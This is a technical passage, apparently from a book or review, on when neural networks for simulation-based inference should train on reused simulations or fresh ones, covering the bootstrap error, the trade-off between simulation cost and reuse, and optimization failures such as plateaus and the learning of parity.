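Biologists have confirmed very few recombination hotspots experimentally, so Chan and colleagues relied mainly on simulated data, including when they compared their network with LDhot, an established statistical test for hotspots. Both methods did well on windows with a flat background recombination rate. On realistic recombination maps, LDhot was almost no better than guessing, but the labels in that test followed the same definition of a hotspot that the network had trained on. Chan and colleagues believe LDhot's true performance is somewhere between these two results.

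In *BayesFlow 2*, Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) describe a Python library for amortized inference that offers both ways of training. Its online mode calls the simulator again for every batch. They consider validation data unnecessary in this mode because no simulation is used twice. In the offline mode, they recommend checking the loss on separate simulations to detect overfitting. Offline training is often preferable when the simulator is slow. It also tends to run faster when the simulator is fast, because the computer can load the stored data into the graphics processor in advance. Researchers may therefore want to know how much accuracy they would lose by training on a large stored set instead of fresh simulations.

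### Fifty thousand images and five million

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured this loss for hundreds of networks that classify images. Theorists usually write a network's test error as its training error plus the generalization gap. A large network can often reach a training error of zero, and then the formula states only that the test error equals the gap. Nakkiran and colleagues instead compare the network after $t$ steps, $f_t$, with a twin $f_t^{\text{iid}}$. The twin has the same architecture, batch size and step sizes, but trains on fresh examples at every step. With $E$ for the test error,

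$$E(f_t) = E(f_t^{\text{iid}}) + \big[E(f_t) - E(f_t^{\text{iid}})\big].$$

They call the bracket the bootstrap error, after a statistical method that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from a single sample. It can be negative, since a network trained on repeated examples may do better than an otherwise identical network trained on fresh ones.

This split does not require the empirical risk minimizer, which nobody can compute for a large network. If we subtract the Bayes risk from both sides, the twin's term becomes its excess risk, which is the approximation error plus the error that remains after one-pass training. In the running example, the average excess risk is about 0.00005 after one pass over 10,000 fresh pairs with the shrinking step, and about 0.005 after 100 passes over 100 stored pairs. Nearly all of the excess risk from training on stored pairs is therefore bootstrap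 error.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has only 50,000 training images, which is too few to train the twin. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore generated 6 million similar images with a diffusion model, an image-generating network, and labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. They trained each network on 50,000 generated images for 100 passes and its twin on 5 million generated images, each used once. A network trained on 50,000 of the generated images classified 91.2% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the generated images are fairly close to the real ones.

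Both runs stopped when the fixed-set network's training error fell to 1%, or at the end of the 100 passes if that came first. Once its training error is that low, the fixed-set network hardly changes, while its twin would continue to improve. The claim that the gap is small therefore applies only up to the stopping time.

They report the soft error, which is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. For standard architectures trained with three different initial step sizes, the soft errors of the two runs were very close. Nakkiran and colleagues then drew 500 random convolutional architectures with between 70,000 and 5.5 million weights, and the soft errors at the end of training were often within 3% of each other. For comparison, ResNet-18, a standard network, misclassified 10.6% of new images after training on 50,000 generated ones. If 3% means percentage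 points, a difference of that size would be more than a quarter of ResNet-18's error.

Another experiment used real photographs of hunting dogs and birds, with 10,000 images in the fixed set. Only 155,000 images were available in total, so the "fresh" run only approximated training on fresh data: it went through all of them up to eight times, with different random crops and flips each time.

Enlarging the fixed set reduced the gap, but it mainly delayed the point at which the network had fitted the set, which left more time for the test error to fall. Random crops and flips of the training images had a similar effect. In theory, the gap should also shrink as the fixed set grows. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) derives the training curves for a fixed set and for fresh batches in networks without the nonlinear function $\sigma$. It shows that both approach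 the curve of gradient descent on the population risk, the first as the fixed set grows and the second as the batches grow.

### Where the two runs differ

The gap between training on a fixed set and training on fresh data was larger for small training sets and for training without random crops and flips. It can also be large when the test error rises and then falls again during training. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a linear example with 1,000 input variables, ten with variance 1 and the rest with variance 0.1. The label equals the first variable. With 20 training examples, the fresh-data run did much better, because 20 examples are too few to determine 1,000 weights.

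They then changed the label to the sign of the first input and used 100 examples. The difference between the runs was now small, even though the generalization gap grew large. No linear predictor can reproduce a sign, so even the best one has a mean squared error of 0.36, and this error affects both runs equally. A small bootstrap error can therefore mean that both runs are limited by the same approximation error.

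Two networks with similar soft error can also have different log losses. Suppose there are two classes, and 80% of the images of a certain kind belong to class A. A fresh-data network that has learned these probabilities always answers A and is wrong 20% of the time. A network that has memorized noisy labels behaves roughly as if it sampled each answer at random with the same 80–20 frequencies, so it is wrong 32% of the time. The soft error is 32% for both, because the fresh-data network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.2 when A is correct and 0.8 when it is not. Nakkiran and colleagues chose soft error partly because it lets the gap vanish as data and networks grow.

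The two networks differ clearly in log loss. If the memorizing network gives each of its answers a probability of 0.99, its average log loss is 1.48, compared with 0.50 for the fresh-data network. In the image experiments, the test losses of the two ResNet-18 runs diverged drastically while their soft errors stayed close. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that training to convergence on the fixed set makes the weights grow and pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Someone who needs a posterior from the network minimizes log loss, so a small gap in soft error is not enough for them. The result is consistent with the poor calibration that Chan and colleagues found after many passes over 10,000 windows.

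The image labels were also less noisy than those of a typical scientific simulator. A classifier assigned each label from the image alone, so the label is a function of the input and a perfect predictor would make no errors. Reusing training examples may therefore increase error more with simulated data, where a network can also fit the noise in the labels.

Reusing data also hurt in the linear problem of Ranade and Sahai, where training for one pass with a large step size gives good predictions on new data. In later passes with the same step size, the gradients spiked and the test error rose, and reshuffling the data only moved the spikes. A step size small enough to be stable over many passes hardly improved on always guessing zero.

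### Speed on fresh data and ordinary test error

During the first pass over a fixed training set, every example is new, so the run is equivalent to training on fresh data. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, this lasts about 390 steps. If the fixed-set and fresh-data runs stay close until the network has fitted the fixed set, the test error of the fixed-set run after $t$ steps is roughly that of the fresh-data run after $t$ steps. The error of the fresh-data run depends on how quickly the architecture and optimizer lower the population risk, so a network that learns quickly from unlimited data should also do well on a limited set.

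Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and a fully connected network. The fully connected network can represent every function the convolutional one can, so its approximation error is no larger. Both networks reached almost zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network had a much lower test error. The usual explanation is that, of the many functions that fit the training set perfectly, gradient descent finds a better one when the network is convolutional. In the fresh-data runs, where there is no fixed set to fit perfectly, the convolutional network's error also fell much faster, and both networks' test errors were nearly identical to those in the fixed-set runs.

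Pretraining gave a similar result. When a network pretrained to generate images was trained further on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, starting from its final version gave a lower test error than starting from an early version. The final version also learned faster on fresh data. These experiments show that faster learning on fresh data and lower test error on a fixed training set tend to go together, but they do not rule out that some other property of the architecture improves both.

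Later work reproduced the shape of the curves. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, trained networks on the generated CIFAR images, on the ImageNet photo collection and on text from the web. For ImageNet, the "fresh" run was ten passes over the data with random changes to the images. The fixed-set runs first followed the fresh-data runs and then levelled off, at a higher loss if the batches were large. With fresh data, larger batches always did better for the same number of steps. Noise in the gradient therefore helped the final network only when examples were repeated. Weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks the weights a little at every step, sometimes improved the fresh-data runs too, whereas Chan and colleagues found no benefit from dropout.

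*The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) explains the pattern for kernel regression, which describes the training of very wide networks. The error curves for all sizes of training set overlap early on, then the training and test errors leave the common curve at about the same time. But a model that learns faster does not always predict better. In experiments with one trainable layer on top of random features, *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (2021) reports that a model with the problem's symmetry built in generalized better than a general-purpose model, which optimized faster but failed to generalize.

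### Tasks where repeated examples do better

With some tasks, the fixed set wins even at the same number of steps. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on arithmetic problems that a computer can generate without limit. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two integers up to a million. The score is how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the network predicts correctly. Another was to multiply two such integers and return the remainder after division by 67. The table gives average scores for up to about a billion training examples on the first task and for 600 million on the second:

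| Distinct examples | 1 million | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 100 million | All fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisors predicted correctly | 21 | 38 | 62 | 60 | 37 | 27 |
| Accuracy on remainders (%) | 1.6 | 3.8 | 40.4 | 59.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

Networks trained on the smallest sets overfit, while those trained on fresh data did not. On the second task, 7 of 25 networks trained on 50 million distinct examples reached 99% accuracy. None of the 30 networks trained on fresh examples did better than chance, and none of another 19 learned the task even after 2 billion examples. Because all the networks had the same architecture, the 7 successes show that it can represent a nearly perfect solution, so the approximation error is small. The error of the fresh-data networks is therefore optimization error, and the bootstrap error is negative.

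Charton and Kempe also mixed repeated examples with examples used only once. On the second task, they trained on 25 million examples repeated 18 times and 150 million used once, for the same total of 600 million, and reached 92% accuracy. They selected the repeated examples at random, and choosing them more carefully did not improve the result.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found the same effect in several other tasks and traced its cause. In one task, the input is a list of 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of six of them. The network has to discover which six. It converged in 1,500 steps when trained on 16,384 of the roughly one million possible inputs, with the whole set used at every step. Training on all possible inputs took more than 2,000 steps. Each step on the full set also required far more computation, so using the small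 set saved about 99% of the total.

The first layer must learn which inputs are relevant, but its gradient is proportional to the second layer's weights, which start small. On a small training set, chance correlations between inputs and labels make the second layer grow quickly, which speeds up learning in the first layer. Over the whole distribution, these correlations cancel. To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues first trained networks on a small set with random labels, then switched to the full data with correct labels. This gave a similar speedup, although the random labels contain no information about the task.

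The advantage of repetition shrank or disappeared when Liu and colleagues adjusted the initial weights or the step size of each layer separately. With the right settings, the network trained on all inputs did as well as the one trained on the small set, but finding these settings took a large search, and the small set worked well over a wider range of settings. They report that the advantage does not occur in linear regression, and they suspect that it requires a non-convex loss.

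Other recent results are mixed. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), repeating material across training examples made transformers learn a task about twice as fast, but too much repetition led them to strategies that failed on test data without repetition. In *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025), training for several passes over a smaller set of question-answering examples gave significantly worse results than training on unique examples with the same total amount of text. The unique examples were also more varied, which may explain part of the difference.

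The labels in the divisor, remainder and product tasks are exact, so repeating an example reinforces a correct answer. With a scientific simulator, the label is one random draw from the posterior, so repeating an example also reinforces the noise in its label. In the comparisons that favour fresh data, the fresh-data runs might have done even better with settings chosen for them. Chan and colleagues used one step-size schedule for both runs, and Nakkiran and colleagues always gave a network and its twin the same settings.

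## Reusing simulations when the simulator is slow

Chan and colleagues used 100 times as many simulations in their fresh-data runs as in their runs on a fixed set. This was practical because their simulator produced a million DNA windows in only about five hours. If one simulation takes a minute, a million take almost two years on a single processor, so researchers have to train on each simulation more than once.

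### The price of an update

Measure computing time in units of one gradient computation for one example, and suppose that a simulation takes $c$ units. If training uses each simulation $k$ times, the average cost of processing an example is

$$1 + \frac{c}{k}.$$

With $c = 10$, each use of an example takes 11 units of computing time if examples are used once and 2 units if they are used ten times, so the same computing time allows 5.5 times as many weight updates. Further reuse helps less, since a hundred uses reduce the time to 1.1 units and no amount of reuse can bring it below 1. If a simulation takes only a tenth of a unit, using each example ten times reduces the time from 1.1 units to 1.01, which is hardly worth the risk of overfitting.

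The extra updates also come from fewer distinct simulations. A budget of 110 million units allows 10 million simulations used once each, or 5.5 million used ten times each. The term "simulation budget" doesn't show how many times each simulation is used. According to *Fast and Robust Simulation-Based Inference With Optimization Monte Carlo* (2025), it often means the number of distinct pairs of parameters and data, and this number drives the computation needed for both simulation and training.

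Deistler and colleagues advise that training rarely takes up most of the total compute, which suggests that $c$ is often large in practice. Simulators can also fail for some parameter values, which increases $c$ further. If half of the runs fail, each usable simulation takes twice as much compute. When failures affect more than 1% of parameters and cluster in one region, they recommend training an extra classifier to predict which runs will fail before running the simulator.

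Reusing simulations across training runs is less risky than reusing them within one run. Suppose a researcher compares architectures by training 20 networks, each with a single pass over the same stored simulations. Each network trains only on examples that are new to it, so its gradients are unbiased, and with $c = 10$ the compute per example is 1.5 units instead of 11. The best of the 20 scores slightly overstates that network's performance, so the network needs to be checked on new simulations.

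### Ways to supply the examples

The most common scheme for a slow simulator is a fixed set with early stopping:

1. Draw the parameters, run the simulator once for each and store the pairs.
2. Set some of the pairs aside for validation.
3. Make passes over the remaining pairs, and compute the loss on the validation pairs after each pass.
4. Stop when the validation loss has not reached a new low for some number of passes, called the patience, and keep the weights from the best pass.

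The Python package sbi works this way. The example in sbi's *More flexibility over the training loop and samplers* holds out 10% of the simulations, uses minibatches of 200 and sets the patience to 20 passes. These are also the defaults in sbi's training code, which allows up to about two billion passes, so in practice only the validation loss ends a run. *Multifidelity Simulation-based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators* (2025) explains that the patience should not be too short because the validation loss fluctuates by chance, and a run that stops at the first bad pass may underfit. Holding out 10% also means that 1,000 of every 10,000 simulations never contribute to a gradient.

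A second option is to replace all the simulations with new ones after every $k$ passes and continue training from the same weights. The loss on each new set, measured before training on it, is also a check for overfitting that needs no extra simulations, as long as the simulator parameters are new as well.

NeuralEstimators, the Julia and R software by Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues, has separate settings for refreshing the data and the parameters. According to NeuralEstimators' *Training*, the software refreshes both after every pass by default, so training uses each simulation once. The user can instead fix the parameters and refresh only the data, or fix both. The validation set stays fixed in every case. Another setting simulates one minibatch at a time and then deletes it, which saves memory but not computing time.

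Keeping the parameters while refreshing the data makes sense when much of a simulator's work depends only on the parameters. NeuralEstimators' *Advanced usage* gives the example of Gaussian processes, random fields whose values at different places are correlated. Simulating one on a grid of 256 points requires factorizing a 256 × 256 covariance matrix, which takes about 5.6 million arithmetic operations. Each further field with the same parameters takes only about 66,000.

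Reusing parameter values leaves some estimation error, even with unlimited new observations. In the running example, if training keeps 100 values of $\theta$ and draws new observations for them indefinitely, the slope converges to $S/(S+1)$, where $S$ is the average of $\theta^2$ over the stored values. The average excess risk is 0.0025, or about $1/(4n)$ for $n$ stored parameters. An exact fit to 100 stored pairs has an excess risk of 0.0051, so refreshing only the observations removes about half of the estimation error.

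A flexible network with several parameters to estimate could do worse, because it can learn which parameter values are in the stored set. With 10,000 stored values of three parameters, and data that narrow each parameter to 5% of its range, only about one stored value is compatible with a typical dataset. A network could lower its training loss by outputting that value. Validation data simulated from parameter values outside the stored set would reveal this. Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues advise using at least 10,000 to 100,000 parameter vectors, and one to ten datasets per vector are enough.

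A rolling buffer replaces simulations a few at a time. In *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control*, Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues (2026) trained networks to choose among very large families of models, such as models of water diffusion in brain scans. Their simulator normally ran on the CPU and filled a buffer of 100,000 simulations while the network trained on a GPU. A background process replaced simulations that training had used, and training took its next minibatch without waiting. If the simulator falls behind, such a system can reuse old simulations.

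When simulation and training run side by side, their relative speeds determine the amount of reuse. If the simulator produces 1,000 examples per second and the network processes 10,000, each example is used ten times on average, whatever the size of the buffer. Without reuse, the graphics processor would be idle 90% of the time. A larger buffer spreads the uses of each example over a longer period. A buffer of 100,000 examples would keep each one for about 100 seconds.

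*High Throughput Training of Deep Surrogates from Large Ensemble Runs* (2023) describes a buffer that holds data from simulations still in progress. Training can reuse an example until new data replace it. On average, an example stays until the number of new arrivals is about equal to the buffer's capacity. Once the simulations have finished, training continues until the buffer is empty. The paper rejects the classic algorithm for keeping a random sample of a data stream because it would discard some new data before training had used them.

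With a fast simulator, none of this is necessary, because every minibatch can be new. Kühmichel and colleagues train on both a fixed set and fresh data in BayesFlow 2, using a model of predator and prey populations with four unknown parameters. In the first case, they made 80 passes over 10,000 simulated datasets in minibatches of 64, about 12,500 steps. In the second, they ran 10,000 steps on 640,000 simulations. We can't tell from these runs which method is more accurate, because one network returned a full posterior from the raw data and the other returned means and quantiles from hand-made summaries.

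Kühmichel and colleagues found no sign of overfitting or poor calibration after 80 passes over 10,000 simulations, whereas Chan and colleagues' hotspot network was badly calibrated after 100 passes over a set of the same size. One likely reason for the difference is label noise. In the predator–prey model, the data remove about 93% of the prior variance of each parameter, compared with 50% in the running example, so the labels contain little noise for a network to memorize.

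### Refreshing every pass, every 30 passes or never

Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues compared three refresh schedules on a Gaussian process with two unknown parameters. They replaced the simulated data after every pass, after every 30 passes, or never. On each schedule they trained a network with about 600,000 weights and another with about a tenth as many, and tracked the average absolute error on the training and validation data.

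Refreshing the data more often narrowed the gap between training and validation error. With a refresh after every pass, the larger network reached a lower validation error than the smaller one. Frequent refreshing keeps the estimation error low, so the larger network can benefit from its smaller approximation error.

The experiment does not show which schedule to choose when the simulator is slow, because it compares schedules by number of passes rather than by simulations or hours. Refreshing after every pass takes 30 times as many simulations as refreshing after every 30 passes. Under the paper's definition of a pass, a refresh keeps the parameter vectors, so even the most frequent schedule did not train on entirely fresh data.

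Their main experiments combined several ways to reduce computation. They fixed 10,000 parameter vectors, simulated ten new datasets for each before every pass, and stopped after five passes without improvement. They also trained first on small datasets, which take less computation to simulate, and used the resulting weights to start training on larger ones. In a test with 30 fields per dataset, a network first trained on single fields needed far fewer passes than one with random starting weights, and both ended at a similar validation error.

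### Several passes in linear regression

*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) works out how much linear predictors can gain from several passes over the data. It assumes normally distributed inputs with a very large number of independent directions. The input has variance $i^{-a}$ along direction $i$, and this direction contributes $i^{-b}$ to the variance of the label, with $a$ and $b$ both above 1. The label also has noise of variance 1. Stochastic gradient descent takes $L$ steps, each on one example picked at random from $N$ stored ones, with step sizes that shrink during training.

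The result follows from a rough count that ignores constants and logarithms. Gradient descent learns the directions with large variance first, and after $L$ steps it has learned about $L^{1/a}$ of them. The directions that it has not learned add

$$\sum_{i > L^{1/a}} i^{-b} \approx L^{-(b-1)/a}$$

to the excess risk. Each learned direction adds about $1/N$, because its weight fits some of the noise in the $N$ labels, which makes $L^{1/a}/N$ in total. More steps lower the first term and raise the second, and the two are equal at $L = N^{a/b}$, which is $N^{a/b-1}$ passes.

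Lin and colleagues prove that, up to that number of passes, $k$ passes over $N$ examples reach the same excess risk, to within a constant factor, as one pass over $kN$ fresh examples. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$, the limit is $N^{1/3}$ passes, or 10 for 1,000 examples and 100 for a million. The best excess risk falls as $N^{-1/3}$ with repeated passes and as $N^{-1/4}$ with a single pass. In simulations with 1,000 weights, the fitted exponents were close to these values.

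Reuse can therefore save simulations without adding gradient steps. With the same $a$ and $b$, if the number of steps times the number of weights is limited to $10^{12}$, the best choice is about 100 million steps and 10,000 weights. Lin and colleagues show that one pass needs 100 million examples to take that many steps, while repeated passes reach the same rate with only a million.

The gain from extra passes depends on the problem. If $a < b < a+1$, the directions with small variance matter little, and one pass with a well-chosen step size is as good as several. If the network has too few weights, approximation error dominates and extra passes do not help. The theory covers only linear predictors and minibatches of one, without momentum or Adam. Its assumptions also exclude the artificial convex problem in which a second pass at the same step size greatly increases the excess risk.

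### Equal simulations, equal steps and equal time

People who argue about whether reusing simulations helps are often making different comparisons. Some compare more passes with fewer over a fixed number of simulations, while others compare repeated examples with new ones for a fixed number of training steps.

Under the rough formulas for $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$, one pass over a million examples leaves an excess risk of about 0.033, and 100 passes over the same million leave 0.020, so reuse is better when the number of simulations is fixed. Training on 100 million fresh examples takes as many steps as the 100 passes but leaves 0.010, so fresh data are better when the number of steps is fixed.

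The experiments of Chan and colleagues and of Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues compare runs of equal length, and so favour fresh data, although in some tasks repeated examples win even at equal steps. Papers that give every method the same simulation budget compare runs with equal simulations. Neither comparison includes the price of a simulation. A researcher usually has a fixed amount of computing time, and has to split it between simulation and training. The table applies the same formulas to a budget of 110 million units when a simulation costs ten gradient computations:

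| Uses of each simulation | Distinct simulations | Training steps | Risk from unlearned directions | Risk from fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 million | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 5.5 million | 55 million | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 1 million | 100 million | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 million | 109 million | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.106 |

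Using each simulation ten times is better than using it once, because it allows 5.5 times as many steps while fitting only slightly more noise. Using each simulation a hundred times is worse than using it once, because it allows less than twice as many steps as ten uses and leaves only a million simulations. The exact figures depend on constants that the formulas ignore, but too much reuse is far worse here than too little.

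### The effective reuse rate

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* measures the value of repeated passes with a single number. Train for $K$ passes over $N$ examples with the best constant step size, and find the smallest number $N'$ of fresh examples with which one pass, also at its best constant step size, does at least as well. The effective reuse rate is

$$E(K, N) = \frac{N'}{N}.$$

The rate is $K$ if repeated examples are as good as new ones and 1 if the extra passes gain nothing. The rough formulas above give a rate of about 5.6 for ten passes over a million examples and about 6.8 for 100 passes.

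The paper calculates the rate for linear regression with noisy labels, when the inputs vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction. While $K$ is much smaller than $\log N$, the rate is about $K$. When $K$ is much larger, the rate levels off at

$$\frac{\log N}{4} \times \frac{\text{average variance of the inputs over all directions}}{\text{smallest variance in any direction}}.$$

If the average is ten times the smallest, the limit is about 23 for 10,000 examples and 35 for a million. This limit grows with the dataset because repeated passes allow a smaller constant step, which lowers the floor until the noise in the $N$ labels becomes the limiting factor.

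Much of this advantage comes from the constant step size. If the step shrinks during training, one pass comes within a constant factor of the best possible risk, so further passes can reduce the risk by at most a factor of the order of the condition number, however large the dataset. In the running example, where the condition number is 1, one pass with a shrinking step came close to an exact fit, so further passes can improve it very little.

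The paper also solves a case without label noise, in which each example shows one feature and some features are much rarer than others. The limit on useful passes then grows as a power of $N$. In a simulation the exponent was about 0.28, so a dataset 100 times larger could support between three and four times as many useful passes. The limit arises because some features never appear in the dataset, and repeating the data cannot teach a network about them. The same problem occurs when no simulation has reached a rare region of parameter space.

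To test the idea on neural networks, the paper trained a language model with 0.3 billion weights for 100 passes on each of several sets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and compared the results with one pass over 200 billion. Up to about five passes, repeated text was nearly as good as new text. The number of passes at which the rate fell to three quarters of $K$ increased with the logarithm of the dataset size. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier fitted a formula for language models in which the rate depends only on the number of passes:

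$$E(K) = 1 + 15.39\left(1 - e^{-(K-1)/15.39}\right).$$

A formula like this can correct the estimated gain from reusing simulations. If a simulation takes as much compute as 10 gradient computations ($c = 10$), using each simulation ten times allows 5.5 times as many updates for the same compute. But ten passes over the same data count as only 7.8 passes over fresh data, so the real gain is a factor of 4.3. The gain peaks at 4.5 with about 15 uses and falls to 2.9 at 50 uses. If a simulation takes as much compute as 1,000 gradient computations, 50 uses still give a gain of 15. If it takes a tenth as much as one gradient computation, the gain never exceeds a few percent.

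These numbers come from language models, and the best amount of reuse for a scientific simulator could be quite different. It probably depends on whether the network has to return good probabilities or only accurate predictions, because many passes over a fixed set of simulations can make the predicted probabilities worse well before they reduce accuracy.

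## The optimization error that unlimited fresh data leaves

With a fast simulator and a large network, estimation and approximation error can both be very small, which leaves optimization error. Chan and colleagues' guarantee of calibrated posteriors holds only if this error is small too. The one-pass bounds guarantee a small optimization error for convex losses. With a neural network, it can stay large for several reasons, each with a different remedy.

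### Short runs, plateaus and bad minima

Optimization error sometimes remains because the run is too short or the step size too large. In the running example, with one fresh pair per step and a step size of 0.01, the average excess risk is still 0.074 after 50 steps. After 200 steps it has fallen to the floor caused by the constant step size. A longer run fixes the error from stopping too early, and shrinking the step size during training fixes the error from the constant step size.

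Training can also stall on a plateau. Suppose we replace the predictor $ax$ with $vwx$, a network with two layers of one weight each. It can represent the same functions, so its approximation error is still zero. But the gradient for $v$ is proportional to $w$, and the gradient for $w$ is proportional to $v$, so both weights change slowly while both are small. If both start at 0.001 and follow the exact gradient of the population risk with a step size of 0.01, the excess risk falls only from 0.5 to 0.4986 in the first 330 steps, then drops below 0.002 by step 800. The predictor $vwx$ takes about 660 steps to cover half the distance to the best slope, compared with 35 for $ax$. If both weights start at exactly zero, the gradient is zero and the weights never change.

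More training does not help when the weights reach a bad local minimum. For example, the network $v_1\sigma(w_1 x) + v_2\sigma(w_2 x)$, with $\sigma(t) = \max(0,t)$, has two neurons and no constant terms. At $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $v_1 = v_2 = \tfrac14$ it returns $x/2$ for positive observations and 0 for negative ones, which gives an excess risk of 0.25. Responding to negative observations would require a negative $w_j$, which no small change to the weights can produce, so no small change lowers the risk. Fresh data does not remove this minimum, because it is a minimum of the population risk itself. Widening the network makes getting stuck this way less likely. If the signs of the $w_j$ start at random, they all match in half of the starts with two neurons, but in only 1 of 512 with ten.

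### Whether fresh data smooths the loss surface

Chan and colleagues argue that fresh data also reduces optimization error, because training avoids the poor local minima in the empirical risk of a fixed training set. They cite papers by Alon Brutzkus and Amir Globerson (2017) and by Chi Jin, Lydia Liu, Rong Ge and Michael Jordan (2018) for the point that the empirical risk can be jagged even when the population risk is smooth.

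The jaggedness comes from the individual pairs in the set. In the running example, suppose we only want to know whether $\theta$ is positive, and we answer yes whenever $x$ exceeds a threshold $t$. The population error rate is a smooth function of $t$ with a single minimum of 25% at $t = 0$. Now take a set of ten pairs in which $\theta$, in order of increasing $x$, has the signs − − + − − + − + + +. As $t$ moves up past a pair, the error on the set rises by 10 percentage points if that $\theta$ is positive and falls by 10 if it is negative. This error has three local minima, of 30%, 20% and 20%. Losses suitable for gradient descent turn these jumps into gentler bumps.

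The loss surface for a minibatch of 50 fresh examples is even more jagged than that for a fixed set of 10,000. But the bumps are in different places at every step, so they average out.

The argument is sound for minima that exist only in the empirical risk. Mücke and Steinwart constructed an extreme case, a network that fits every training example and otherwise predicts the opposite of the best predictor. A run on fresh data would never settle at such a network. The argument does not cover bad minima or plateaus of the population risk, such as those in the two small networks above.

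Chan and colleagues write that they confirmed the smoother surface in their hotspot experiment, but they compared only test losses, and estimation error alone could explain the differences. Training losses would have been more informative, because if all 20 fixed-set networks reached about the same low loss on their own 10,000 windows, local minima of the empirical risk did not hold them back. Other experiments give the argument little support. In Nakkiran and colleagues' image experiments, networks trained on fixed and on fresh data stayed close until the fixed-set network fitted its examples, so the rougher surface did not slow it down. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, chance correlations in a small training set even sped up learning.

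### A target that the gradient does not reveal

A perfectly smooth loss surface can still be useless for optimization if it is flat. The standard example is parity. Each input is a list of $n$ random bits, and the label indicates whether the sum of the bits in some hidden subset is odd. If we write the bits as 1 and −1, the label is the product of the bits in the subset.

Forty examples almost always identify the right subset among the billion or so subsets of 30 bits, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. Finding the subset is also easy, because each label gives one linear equation modulo 2, and a computer can solve 30 such equations instantly.

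*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) trained networks on this task. The networks had one hidden layer of $10n$ neurons, and $3n/2$ are enough to represent any parity, so the approximation error was zero. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $n$ grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

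The reason is that two different parities are uncorrelated. Suppose the hidden subset contains bits 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses bits 1, 2 and 4. The product of the two answers is $x_3 x_4$, which averages to zero. The nearly correct guess is therefore right half of the time, the same as a guess with no bits in common, so the learner can't tell from its accuracy that it is close.

This carries over to the gradient. Write $p$ for the network's output, $h$ for the hidden parity and $g_j$ for the derivative of $p$ with respect to weight $j$. Under half the squared loss, the population gradient for that weight is

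$$\mathbb{E}[(p-h)\,g_j] = \mathbb{E}[p\,g_j] - \mathbb{E}[h\,g_j].$$

Only the last term depends on the hidden subset. There are $2^n$ possible parities. Since they are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, they act like perpendicular unit vectors, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of $\mathbb{E}[h\,g_j]$ over all parities add up to $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$. If the subset is picked at random, the average square is therefore $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]/2^n$. Summing over all the weights gives

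$$\text{average squared signal} = \frac{G^2}{2^n}, \qquad G^2 = \sum_j \mathbb{E}[g_j^2].$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this bound for any collection of uncorrelated targets, with the size of the collection in place of $2^n$, and for several losses. The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network would not help.

For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the answer has a typical size of $G/2^{15}$, or about $G/33{,}000$. A single example contributes noise of about $G$, and averaging over $B$ examples reduces this to $G/\sqrt B$. Each step therefore needs about a billion examples to bring the noise down to the size of the signal, and with 40 bits it needs about a trillion. Fresh examples make each gradient unbiased, but with much smaller batches it is still almost entirely noise.

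The result concerns a subset picked at random, and a network can learn the parity of all the bits if its designer knows in advance that this is the target. The formal proof of failure also covers only algorithms that receive gradients with a small arbitrary error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that this does not prove that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn parity, because the right algorithm could reconstruct the subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The gradient on a single example is $(p-h)$ times a vector that anyone who knows the weights and the input can compute, so it determines the label $h$ exactly. What looks like noise in the average therefore contains everything needed to solve the equations, but ordinary training has no mechanism for solving them.

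Few scientific simulators involve an unknown random parity, but the same difficulty occurs with continuous inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report an earlier theorem by Shamir for labels such as $\cos(v \cdot x)$, where $x$ has a smooth distribution and the direction of $v$ is unknown. The signal in the gradient shrinks exponentially as the input dimension and the length of $v$ grow together.

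Splitting the task into parts can restore the signal. In another experiment from the same paper, each input was a set of $k$ small images of a line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped one way. One network trained for 20,000 steps on the final label only, while another also received the slope of each line and trained for 2,500 steps. The gap in accuracy grew quickly with $k$, until the network without the extra labels made no progress. A researcher with a simulator is well placed to use this remedy, because the program computes many intermediate quantities that can serve as extra labels.

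### Small subsets and hidden progress

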